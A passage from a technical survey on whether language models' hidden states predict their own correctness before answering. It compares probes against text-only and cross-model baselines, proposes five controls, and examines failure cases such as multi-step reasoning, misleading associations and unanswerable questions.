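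| AUROC on ParaRel | Llama 3 8B, same subjects | Llama 3 8B, new subjects | Llama 3 70B, same subjects | Llama 3 70B, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sBERT vectors | 0.826 | 0.576 | 0.860 | 0.533 |
| Llama's hidden states | 0.888 | 0.703 | 0.899 | 0.687 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A predictor with no access to Llama reached an AUROC of 0.826, higher than many of the probe results in earlier sections. A probe's AUROC above 0.8 is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if a text-only baseline does clearly worse on the same questions.

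On new subjects, the sBERT predictor lost most of its advantage over guessing. The hidden-state probe also dropped sharply, from 0.888 to 0.703, so it must have relied heavily on the subject as well. But it kept a clear lead, which the subjects it had trained on can't explain.

A much simpler score suggests the same thing. Seo and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, without generating an answer. This score is a single number, so it can hold little information about the subject. It did much worse than the probe on the same subjects, with an AUROC of 0.692, but better than the probe on new subjects, with 0.731. Combining the two gave 0.761. Seo and colleagues found this method much less reliable for long answers.

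### Why the difference in AUROC is not the amount of self-knowledge

Seo and colleagues go a step further and treat the difference as a measurement of what they call self-awareness:

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE

The idea of subtracting the text encoder's AUROC from the probe's comes from the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. The Shapley value uses each factor's marginal contribution, which is how much the result improves when that factor joins the others. The difference in AUROC is a fair measure of how much the probe gains over the text encoder, but it doesn't measure how well the probe's information about the model would predict correctness by itself, because AUROCs aren't additive.

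To see why, suppose two independent signals each have an AUROC of 0.80, and their values follow bell curves with the same spread for successes and failures. The AUROC of the best combination is then given by

z(A)² = z(A₁)² + z(A₂)²

where A₁ and A₂ are the separate AUROCs, A is the combined one, and z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The result is 0.88. Subtraction would credit the second signal with only 0.08. If the first signal had been useless, with an AUROC of 0.50, subtraction would have credited the same second signal with 0.30.

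In the ParaRel results, the difference for Llama 3 8B grew from 0.06 on the same subjects to 0.13 on new ones, and Seo and colleagues infer that the predictor made more use of information about the model. Under the bell-curve assumption, however, the model-side signal would have weakened, with its AUROC falling from about 0.78 to 0.69. The 70-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.68. Real hidden states won't fit the assumption exactly, but the calculation is enough to show that a larger difference doesn't imply a stronger signal.

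The method also relies on Seo and colleagues' assumption that sBERT is too small to hold much factual knowledge. But sBERT also learned from text, so it may still represent famous names differently from obscure ones. If it does, its score partly reflects popularity, and subtracting that score removes part of the signal that shows whether Llama knows the entity.

A weak encoder causes the opposite error, because any question-side shortcut it misses is counted as self-knowledge. In the 48-token test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple surface features. Using a classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight as the baseline roughly halves that lead, because it reached 0.641. The paper also reports that a fine-tuned language model predicts better still from the text, and that across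 questions the hidden states don't beat every such model. These baselines also use the first 48 generated tokens, so the figures don't apply directly to question-only scores.

### Text-only baselines on trivia and on new subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger encoder, an OpenAI model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers. They used these numbers to train two text-only baselines to predict each model's success on TriviaQA. The baselines were logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which can pick up more complicated patterns. They tested both baselines on the same datasets as their probe. The table shows the AUROC averaged over their six models.

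| Predictor, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Text, boosted trees | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Hidden states, difference of means | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, logistic regression on the text beat the probe for five of the six models, and the boosted trees beat it for all six. On cities, birth years and medals, the probe beat logistic regression in 17 of 18 comparisons, losing only on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B. It also did much better on arithmetic for every model. On GSM8K, no method was much better than guessing.

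The boosted trees did best on TriviaQA but usually did worse than logistic regression elsewhere. One would expect this if their extra flexibility let them fit patterns specific to TriviaQA.

The comparison on TriviaQA somewhat favors the text-only baselines, because they used fitted classifiers while the probe used the difference of means. Logistic regression on the hidden states might have closed some of the gap. So the result doesn't show that the question's text contains more information about success than the hidden states do.

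The transfer results are better evidence for the probe because subject and format can't explain them. Every question in the cities dataset asks which country a city is in, and only the city's name changes. The probe's average AUROC was 0.84, so it must be responding to something about the names.

The probe could still be detecting how famous the name in a question is. A language model's hidden states may represent fame in a way that carries over from trivia to cities, while the OpenAI encoder's vectors may not. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe reads a signal of the model's own competence, but their comparison can't rule out fame because a text encoder is too different from a language model. A better comparison would use the hidden states of a second language model, which should represent fame about as well.

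### Swapping one model for another

Kadavath and colleagues tried such a comparison in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset. Model B had trained on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA and looked at the test questions that only one of them answered correctly, which were 650 for A and 826 for B.

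| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Predicted by B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions that it alone got right. If both heads had measured only general difficulty, both would have scored the same set of questions higher. But the differences were small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B.

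Even this pattern doesn't require information from inside the model. Each head was trained on its own model's grades, so if model A is better at literature and model B at sport, a text-only predictor could learn this difference from the grades and produce the same pattern.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the grades fixed and changing the model that learns from them. When the researchers trained both models to predict A's success, A reached an AUROC of 0.8633 and B reached 0.8631. When they trained both to predict B's success, B reached 0.8717 and A reached 0.8460. Averaged over the two tests, the model predicting its own success scored 0.013 higher, close to the 0.01 difference in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

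Training these heads could have changed the hidden states and masked a difference that existed at the start. Ji and colleagues made a similar swap with probes, predicting Llama 2 7B's errors first from its own hidden states and then from those of Mistral 7B, a model of about the same size.

| Accuracy in predicting Llama 2's errors | Llama 2's hidden states | Mistral's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
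| Question answering | 82.55% | 81.00% |
| Dialogue | 74.22% | 72.55% |
| Summarization | 88.95% | 85.42% |
| Translation | 76.90% | 73.14% |

The probe did best with Llama 2's own states on all four tasks, but only by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of what it used was also available from another model. The gap could come from knowledge specific to Llama 2, or Llama 2's states could be easier for this kind of probe to use. Predicting Mistral's errors from both sets of states would help distinguish these explanations, but Ji and colleagues don't report that test.

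### Questions that two models answer differently

This kind of swap can miss real self-knowledge. Suppose Gemma's hidden states show whether Gemma knows an answer. Since Gemma and Llama agree on about four questions in five, that information also predicts Llama's success fairly well. A probe on Gemma's states could therefore match one on Llama's even if each model's states contained information about that model's own knowledge.

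Ashuach and colleagues dealt with this by testing on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. For each model, they fitted logistic regressions to predict whether it would answer correctly from its own hidden states, from those of the other models, and from the vectors of an 8-billion-parameter text encoder.

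The probes were trained on all the questions but tested only on the disagreements. Training on the disagreements alone would defeat the purpose, because Gemma is wrong on those questions whenever Llama is right. A probe on Gemma's states could then predict whether Llama would succeed by detecting whether Gemma would and forecasting the opposite.

On the full test sets, the models' own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. On the disagreements, they did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The gain was modest, about 5% of the gap between the best other probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The researchers then added the larger Qwen3-32B as another source of hidden states to compare against. With it included, the three original models' AUROC advantage, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant.

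The advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable starting around layers 10 to 15. This fits the evidence that models retrieve facts in their middle layers. In mathematics, the models' own states gave no advantage at any depth. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend mostly on its structure, which any capable model can represent.

The factual result is the best evidence here that a probe on a frozen model can read something specific to that model, but the test exaggerates how much. A probe on Gemma's states learns to treat signs that Gemma will succeed as signs that Llama will too, because that is usually true. On questions where only one model is correct, those signs predict the wrong outcome for Llama and lower the probe's AUROC. Part of the gap therefore comes from misleading information about Gemma rather than useful information about Llama.

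Ashuach and colleagues' figures imply that even at the best layer, a probe on a model's own states reached an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the TriviaQA disagreements. These borderline questions are hard to predict in any case. Still, such a probe is unlikely to help much in predicting which of two similar models will answer a question correctly, even if its AUROC on the full test set is 0.8.

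### Five controls

The controls below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. The first three need only the graded answers that anyone building a probe already has, and the last two need a second model. Both sides of every comparison should use the same test questions and the same kind of classifier.

1. Train a text-only baseline. Use a strong text encoder that reads the whole prompt, and also try simple features such as prompt length and, where available, the popularity of the entity. Report the probe's lead over the best baseline, with an interval from repeatedly resampling the test questions. If there is no lead, the hidden states add nothing for these questions, and the text-only baseline may be the better product.

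2. Split by subject. Put whole subjects in either the training set or the test set, as in the second ParaRel comparison, and run the text-only baseline on the same split. A large drop for both predictors means that much of the original score came from recognizing subjects. The probe's score on the new subjects is the better estimate of how it will do on subjects it hasn't trained on.

3. Remove the format. Drop yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, or calculate the AUROC within each format. Ashuach and colleagues used a more thorough version. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these in a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for that sentence. On TriviaQA, it kept 75% of the original probe's advantage over guessing. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, it kept none. A high score after this step rules out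 format as the main explanation, but it leaves subject and popularity.

4. Use another model's hidden states. Choose a second model of similar size and ability, and train a probe on its states to predict the first model's success. Then do the reverse, and average the advantage of each model's own states over the two directions. Otherwise, a model with generally better hidden states can look as if it has self-knowledge, or can hide the other model's. A match between the two probes means that the signal isn't specific to one model, or that the models agree too often for this test to reveal a difference.

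5. Test on questions that the two models answer differently. Train on all the questions, and restrict only the test. This control needs a large test set, because similar models disagree on only about a fifth of factual questions. From 1,000 questions, a builder would get about 200 disagreements. If the first model were right on half of them, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.04, larger than the layer-averaged advantages that Ashuach and colleagues found. Their TriviaQA comparisons used between 1,588 and 2,320 disagreements per pair of models.

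## Where prediction from the question alone breaks down

A probe can pass all five of these controls and still fail on whole classes of question. Probes do well on trivia because a model does much of its fact retrieval, successfully or not, before it writes its first token. Other errors leave less to detect at that point. A model can make a mistake in a calculation it hasn't started yet, retrieve a false association the same way it retrieves a true one, or face a question that has no answer. If a test set contains few such questions, a predictor can fail on most of them and still get a high AUROC.

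### Calculations that still lie ahead

A model often writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before it answers a mathematics problem. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the problem in 67% of its attempts. A question-only score estimates how hard the problem is for this model, so at best it can predict that 67% success rate.

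*LLMs Encode Their Failures* measures how good such estimates are. Probes fitted to trivia had ranked GSM8K problems little better than chance, so the researchers trained theirs on mathematics and code. Their main test uses about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for secondary-school students. Each problem has a human difficulty score, estimated from which students got it right using a statistical method called item response theory. The researchers trained one set of linear probes to predict this score and another to predict the model's own success rate, using 640 problems for training and 2,975 for testing.

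The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model gpt-oss-20b has three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| What is predicted, and from what | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
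| Success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, small neural network | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Success rate, words in the prompt | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, prompt length | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes predicted how hard problems are for humans much better than they predicted the model's success rate. Coarse measurement explains some of the gap, since the success rates for gpt-oss-20b come from only five answers per problem and can take six values. But the researchers sampled 50 answers per problem from the Qwen model, and the correlation for its success rate was still only 0.64.

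The probe's correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the reasoning effort rose. The paper concludes that the signal in the hidden states becomes harder to extract. But the predictors that don't use hidden states also got worse, and the probe's lead over a predictor based on the words in the prompt hardly changed (0.16 at low effort, 0.19 at medium and 0.15 at high). A simpler explanation is that the success rate itself becomes harder to predict, because a model that reasons for longer solves most of the problems that look hard, and its remaining failures depend less on anything visible in the question.

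Human difficulty also predicts the model's difficulty less well as reasoning effort increases. The correlation between the human scores and the probe's predicted difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every setting, the probe predicted which problems the model would fail better than the human scores did. Yet gpt-oss-20b kept writing more for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A long chain of reasoning therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the model will fail, and a predictor trained on human difficulty labels would flag many problems that a strong model can solve.

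### Does more reasoning make failures unpredictable?

The study's best-known result is about predicting whether the most common of five sampled answers is correct. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for gpt-oss-20b, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME competition.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
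| Small neural network | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Prompt length | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The linear probe's predictions got worse as the model improved. At high effort, a nonlinear probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76. The researchers infer that the hidden states still contain the information, but in a form that a single direction can't capture. The nonlinear probe did not similarly improve predictions of the success rate on AMC problems, where its correlation at high effort was only 0.11. There were 640 training problems, so overfitting may be part of the reason.

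These averages are less reliable than they look, because AIME contributes only two failures at high effort. With two failures, the AUROC of a probe with no information would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the linear probe's average of 0.64 weights the three benchmarks equally, its AIME score of 0.286 means that its MATH and GSM8K scores average about 0.82, which is higher than the low-effort average for all three.

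The nonlinear probe's recovery has the same weakness. An increase of 0.36 on AIME alone would raise the average by 0.12, and ranking two problems differently could produce that increase. The AMC results come from far more problems and show a real decline with effort, but text-only predictors decline too.

How well a forecast works also depends on whether the system gives a single answer or picks the most common of several. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model gave one greedy answer and 0.76 when it used the most common of five. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe did worse with one greedy answer (0.68) than with the most common of five (0.85). For that model's greedy answers, prompt length alone did better than the probe, at 0.73.

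Length limits can badly distort correctness labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of a model's answers to 600 GSM8K problems were marked correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were unfinished solutions. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict which problems need long solutions, and that prediction stops being useful when the limit is raised.

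### Programs that don't exist yet

A program is also work the model has yet to do, but the probe for Qwen3-4B in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* predicted success well, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.657 for prompt length alone. To check whether the probe was reading length, the paper fits a straight line that predicts each number in the hidden state from the prompt's length n, then keeps only what the line doesn't explain:

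h′ = h − (a + bn)

The line was fitted only on the training tasks. A probe on the adjusted hidden states still reached 0.842. More flexible models of prompt length reached at most 0.657, so a curved relation between length and success doesn't explain the result either.

Length is only one property of a task, though, and the 444 tasks, from a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, range from easy to hard. The paper has no baseline that uses the task's words. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* has one for LiveCodeBench, but it tests different models and has a looser target, counting a task as solved if any of five programs passes the task's tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, and a classifier based on how often each word appears in the prompt had 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the word-count classifier did slightly better than the probe,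 at 0.83 against 0.81.

The probe's scores were highest for the weakest models. The Qwen coder solved only 14% of the tasks, and separating a few easy tasks from many hard ones may require little knowledge of the model. For gpt-oss-20b, which solved 77% to 79%, the probe's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.71. So a high score on code is good evidence that the probe can recognize tasks that are hard for a given model, but weaker evidence that it can detect a flaw in a program the model hasn't written yet.

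A forecast of failure can still be useful for code, because retrying seldom helped Qwen3-4B. It failed 266 of the 444 tasks on the first attempt and solved only 20 of those in up to four more attempts, even though it was shown its previous program and the error message each time.

### What the first tokens of reasoning add

If the question alone contains too little information, the start of the model's reasoning may supply more. *Operational Proto-Introspection* tests this on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. In the synthetic logic task, the model gets a few facts and rules and must judge whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

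A simpler explanation for the probe's AUROC of 0.758 at 48 tokens was that some logic questions are harder than others. Prompt length and the number of proof steps gave an AUROC of 0.686 without any hidden states. The researcher therefore generated 1,164 new questions at the two deepest proof levels and built a stronger baseline that combined the probabilities of the tokens written so far with six facts about the question. One of these facts was the correct option, which a deployed predictor wouldn't have.

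| Predictor on the second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.681 |
| Hidden states over the first 48 tokens | 0.683 |
| Baseline plus the hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.709 |
| Baseline plus the first 48 tokens | 0.734 |
| Baseline plus both | 0.758 |

The hidden state at the last prompt token, the usual input for a question-only score, improved on the baseline by only 0.028. Adding the first 48 tokens gave another 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089). On this task, the hidden state after reading the question contained little information about whether the model would answer correctly, beyond the question's difficulty.

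A further test removes the effect of question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A question-only score would be at 50%, because it is the same for both answers. The probe on the first 48 tokens gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, using information that did not exist when the model finished reading the question.

But much of it was visible in the text. A simple classifier that counts words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. On the first set of questions, a fine-tuned DeBERTa text model reached an AUROC of 0.770 and the probe reached 0.758, a difference that chance could easily explain. The probe did beat a second text model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reached 0.552. So a builder who waits for the first 48 tokens should try a text classifier on them before relying on hidden states.

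Both kinds of predictor may have been detecting haste. In 78% of the right-and-wrong pairs in the second set, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first. The probe scored 76% on those pairs and 52%, about chance, on the others. The researcher ran this check after seeing the main result.

The advantage also didn't clearly carry over to ordinary mathematics. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, hidden states from the first 96 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.678, but the interval for the gain included zero. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe chose the right one 53% of the time, again close to chance. There were few wrong answers to learn from, so this test could have missed a moderate effect.

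### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also fail on a fact it has already given correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. The models were usually consistent. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of the questions got six correct answers, and most of the others got none.

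The researchers then took the questions with six correct answers and changed the surrounding prompt. Some versions included an instruction to be truthful, and others were worded like ordinary requests for help. Depending on the model, prompt and dataset, 3.7% to 13.9% of the answers became wrong. With a standard prompt, Mistral 7B correctly answered that the Java Trench was in the Indian Ocean. With an instruction to give replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision", it answered that the trench was in the Pacific.

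Simhi and colleagues checked that the models still had the facts by steering the models' hidden states towards those of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on trivia questions that the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference supports dividing facts into known and unknown, although most errors on known facts remained.

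Different models shared few of these errors on known facts. The Jaccard similarity between models' sets of errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. A predictor of general difficulty will therefore miss most of them. A text-only predictor that receives the question without its instructions will miss them too, because it gives the same score whichever prompt the user writes. A probe on the last prompt token could in principle do better, since a different prompt produces a different hidden state. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to recognize the errors, but those probes used the last token of the answer, not of the prompt.

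They did test one score that is available before the model answers, the probability of the most likely first token. They chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. For Mistral 7B, 17.6% of the errors on known trivia facts still scored above the threshold, as did 39.6% of those on Natural Questions. Across all the models and three measures of certainty, the share of errors on the confident side ranged from 9% to 43%.

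Further training as a chat assistant made high confidence less reliable. In one test, about a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. So a threshold chosen on one version can accept many more errors on the other.

### Recalling the wrong fact

Strong associations cause a related failure. If many texts mention Barack Obama together with Chicago, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association would produce a correct answer to a question about where Obama worked. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the recalled fact answers the question.

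They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata. They sorted the errors as follows:

1. Let the model complete the sentence, and grade the answer.
2. Run the model again, but stop later tokens from attending to the subject's name.
3. Measure how much this changes the probabilities of the next token.
4. Call an error "associated" if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

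In an unassociated error, the name in the question has little influence on the answer. A model asked where the obscure Brenda Johnston was born might say "Portland", much as it would for many other people. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each kind of error to distinguish it from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC on test sets with equal numbers of errors and correct answers.

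| Predictor | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
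| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All of the methods worked well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the probes were only moderately better than chance, and the probability of the answer did not help.

The sorting method exaggerates the contrast. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on the name, and correct answers also depend strongly on it, so the two groups are similar partly because of the definition. Their last-token probe also used only the top layer, and middle layers often do better in layer sweeps. But they found other similarities that the definition doesn't guarantee. For example, disrupting the hidden states at the name affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way.

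An overall AUROC can conceal this weakness. For any single predictor, it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of failure, weighted by how common each kind is:

AUROC = s₁A₁ + s₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the failures and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs against the same set of successes. Suppose one probe scored 0.69 on Llama's associated errors and 0.93 on the others. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's failures, so the overall figure would be 0.89, which looks good for a probe that misses many of them. A real probe has to learn both kinds together, and this makes it worse. When Cheang and colleagues mixed the two in training, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

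The shares also depend on how popular the subject is. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's failures on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular, because the model more often had something to recall about popular subjects. Users are likely to ask about popular subjects more often than these appear in a test set drawn evenly from Wikidata, so the test can make a probe look better than it will be in use.

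Training Llama to refuse had the same problem. After training on examples of unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had been answering correctly. Training on associated errors raised the 28% rate only to 33%.

### Having the facts and choosing wrongly

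Larger and newer models also make mistakes with facts they have learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. The description fits both people until a final condition rules one out. In one example, the choice is between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the final condition is that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the correct answer is Witten.

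The researchers also asked, in separate conversations, whether each candidate had received the prize. They call these yes-or-no questions "probes", but they are unrelated to the classifiers on hidden states that go by the same name. If a model answers both questions correctly and still chooses Einstein, a missing fact probably isn't the cause.

| Model | Error rate, low reasoning | Error rate, high reasoning | Errors with both facts right, low reasoning | Errors with both facts right, high reasoning |
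|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 errors at its low reasoning setting, and in 424 of them (60.66%) it had both underlying facts right. This percentage somewhat overstates what the model knows, because guessing on two yes-or-no questions would get both right a quarter of the time. Claude chose the wrong scientist in 19% of cases when it had both facts right and in 40% when it did not. When the prompt included profiles of both candidates, its error rate fell to 0.17%.

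More reasoning reduced Claude's errors by about three quarters and DeepSeek's by a similar amount. Whether such a model answers correctly can therefore depend on whether it compares the two facts while reasoning, a step that comes after it has read the question.

Fame can't replace a better predictor here. Claude at low reasoning was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, and 34% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role.

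No one has published a question-only probe on Scientist QA, but Hu and colleagues tried six detectors on finished answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Without outside evidence, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.66, and the three that read the model's internal states scored 0.57 to 0.66. A question-only predictor would have less information than these detectors, so a high score from one would be surprising.

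In a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequency of an association causes such errors. They trained three small models further on invented people and facts, and varied how often a fact appeared with one person rather than another. In all three models, each increase in this imbalance strengthened the preference for the person who had appeared with the fact more often.

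They also sorted errors on several datasets by apparent cause, using repeated answers and separate checks of what the model could do. On TriviaQA, 47.6% of errors came from wrong knowledge (false beliefs) and 37.4% from missing knowledge. On the Scientist QA questions for which the model had both facts, 57% of errors came from a misleading association in the question. The labels are approximate and the checks differed between datasets, but the results suggest why a score on trivia is a poor guide to Scientist QA. Missing knowledge is easier to detect than a false belief or a distraction, and the mix of causes varies greatly between datasets.

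Some errors don't involve recall. Hu and colleagues describe a person who wants to use a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompt contains everything the model needs and uses only familiar words, so a predictor can't rely on unfamiliar names or rare facts as warning signs.

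### Questions that have no answer

A question may also rest on a false premise, such as "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", or ask for something that the accompanying document doesn't contain. The success rate for such a question depends on how the builder chooses to grade replies that point out the problem. If they count as correct, the success rate is their share of all replies. If the answer key has no entry for them, every reply is marked wrong.

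Ordinary trivia datasets give a probe few or no training examples of questions with false premises, because nearly every question in them has an answer. Gemma 2's features for unknown names may not help either, because a question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize contains only familiar names.

A predictor that is well calibrated on answerable questions will be overconfident overall if it gives similar scores to questions that have no answer. Suppose its forecasts average 0.7 on both kinds, one question in five has no answer, and the model always attempts an answer. The model's real success rate is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, rather than the forecast 0.7. A test set of only answerable questions would not reveal this error.

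Early work found that models represent whether a question is answerable. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models questions with passages that might or might not contain the answer. Simple classifiers could often distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the models' hidden states, even when the model went on to invent an answer. The hidden state for the first decoded token was often a strong indicator, so the signal is present at the point where the model moves from reading the question to answering it.

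Such a classifier solves a different problem from P(IK) because, as with the SelfAware questions, the label doesn't depend on the model. The two forecasts can work together. If any attempt at an unanswerable question counts as wrong,

P(correct) = P(answerable) × P(correct if answerable)

and the builder can train each part on suitable questions.

Unanswerable questions are hard to detect when they differ in kind from those the detector was trained on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Gemma 2, using several datasets that define answerability in different ways. On data like the training data, ordinary probes on the hidden states did better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder. On other datasets, the results for both varied widely. A detector trained to notice that a passage lacks the answer may therefore fail on questions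 with false premises, so a builder who expects both kinds needs to test on both and score them separately.

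## Comparing the forecast with scores computed after an answer exists

Many of the failures described above happen while the model is writing. It makes a mistake in a calculation, or it has learned both scientists' records but still picks the wrong scientist. A score computed after the answer may catch such mistakes, but the system has to generate the answer first. How much more accurate the score is than the forecast depends on how the model selects its words, how long its answers are and what makes the questions hard.

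### The ceiling on a question-only score

A question-only score is the same for every answer sampled for a question, so it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones to the same question, even if it exactly matches the model's success rate on every question.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that the model gets right 90% of the time and 1,000 that it gets right 30% of the time. A perfect forecast gives 0.9 to every question in the first group and 0.3 to every question in the second. If the model answers each question once, the first group should produce 900 successes and 100 failures, and the second 300 successes and 700 failures. That makes 1,200 × 800 = 960,000 pairs of a success and a failure:

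- In 900 × 700 = 630,000 pairs, the success comes from the easier group and the failure from the harder one, so the order is right.
- In 300 × 100 = 30,000 pairs, it is the other way round, so the order is wrong.
- In the other 300,000 pairs, both come from the same group. They tie, and each counts as half.

AUROC = (630,000 + 150,000) / 960,000 = 0.8125

Unlike a question-only score, an after-answer score can be expected to do better on this test, because it can give different values to a right answer and a wrong answer from the same group.

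The ceiling depends on how success rates are spread across questions. If they were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the ceiling would be 0.83. If half the questions had a success rate of 99% and half had 1%, it would be 0.99. Trivia is closer to the second case, since Simhi and colleagues found that most questions got either six right answers out of six or none. A builder can estimate the ceiling by sampling several answers to each test question. With few samples, the estimate will be too high, because measured success rates are more spread out than the true ones.

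Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the answer, so a perfect forecast is possible in principle. In practice, a forecast can use only what the model has computed by the end of a single pass over the prompt, and only the part of that a probe can read. Writing a 500-token answer takes about 500 further passes, each of which can build on the earlier ones, and a question-only score can't use any of them.

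### Scores that use the answer

The simplest after-answer score is token likelihood, the average log-probability that the model gave to the answer's n tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

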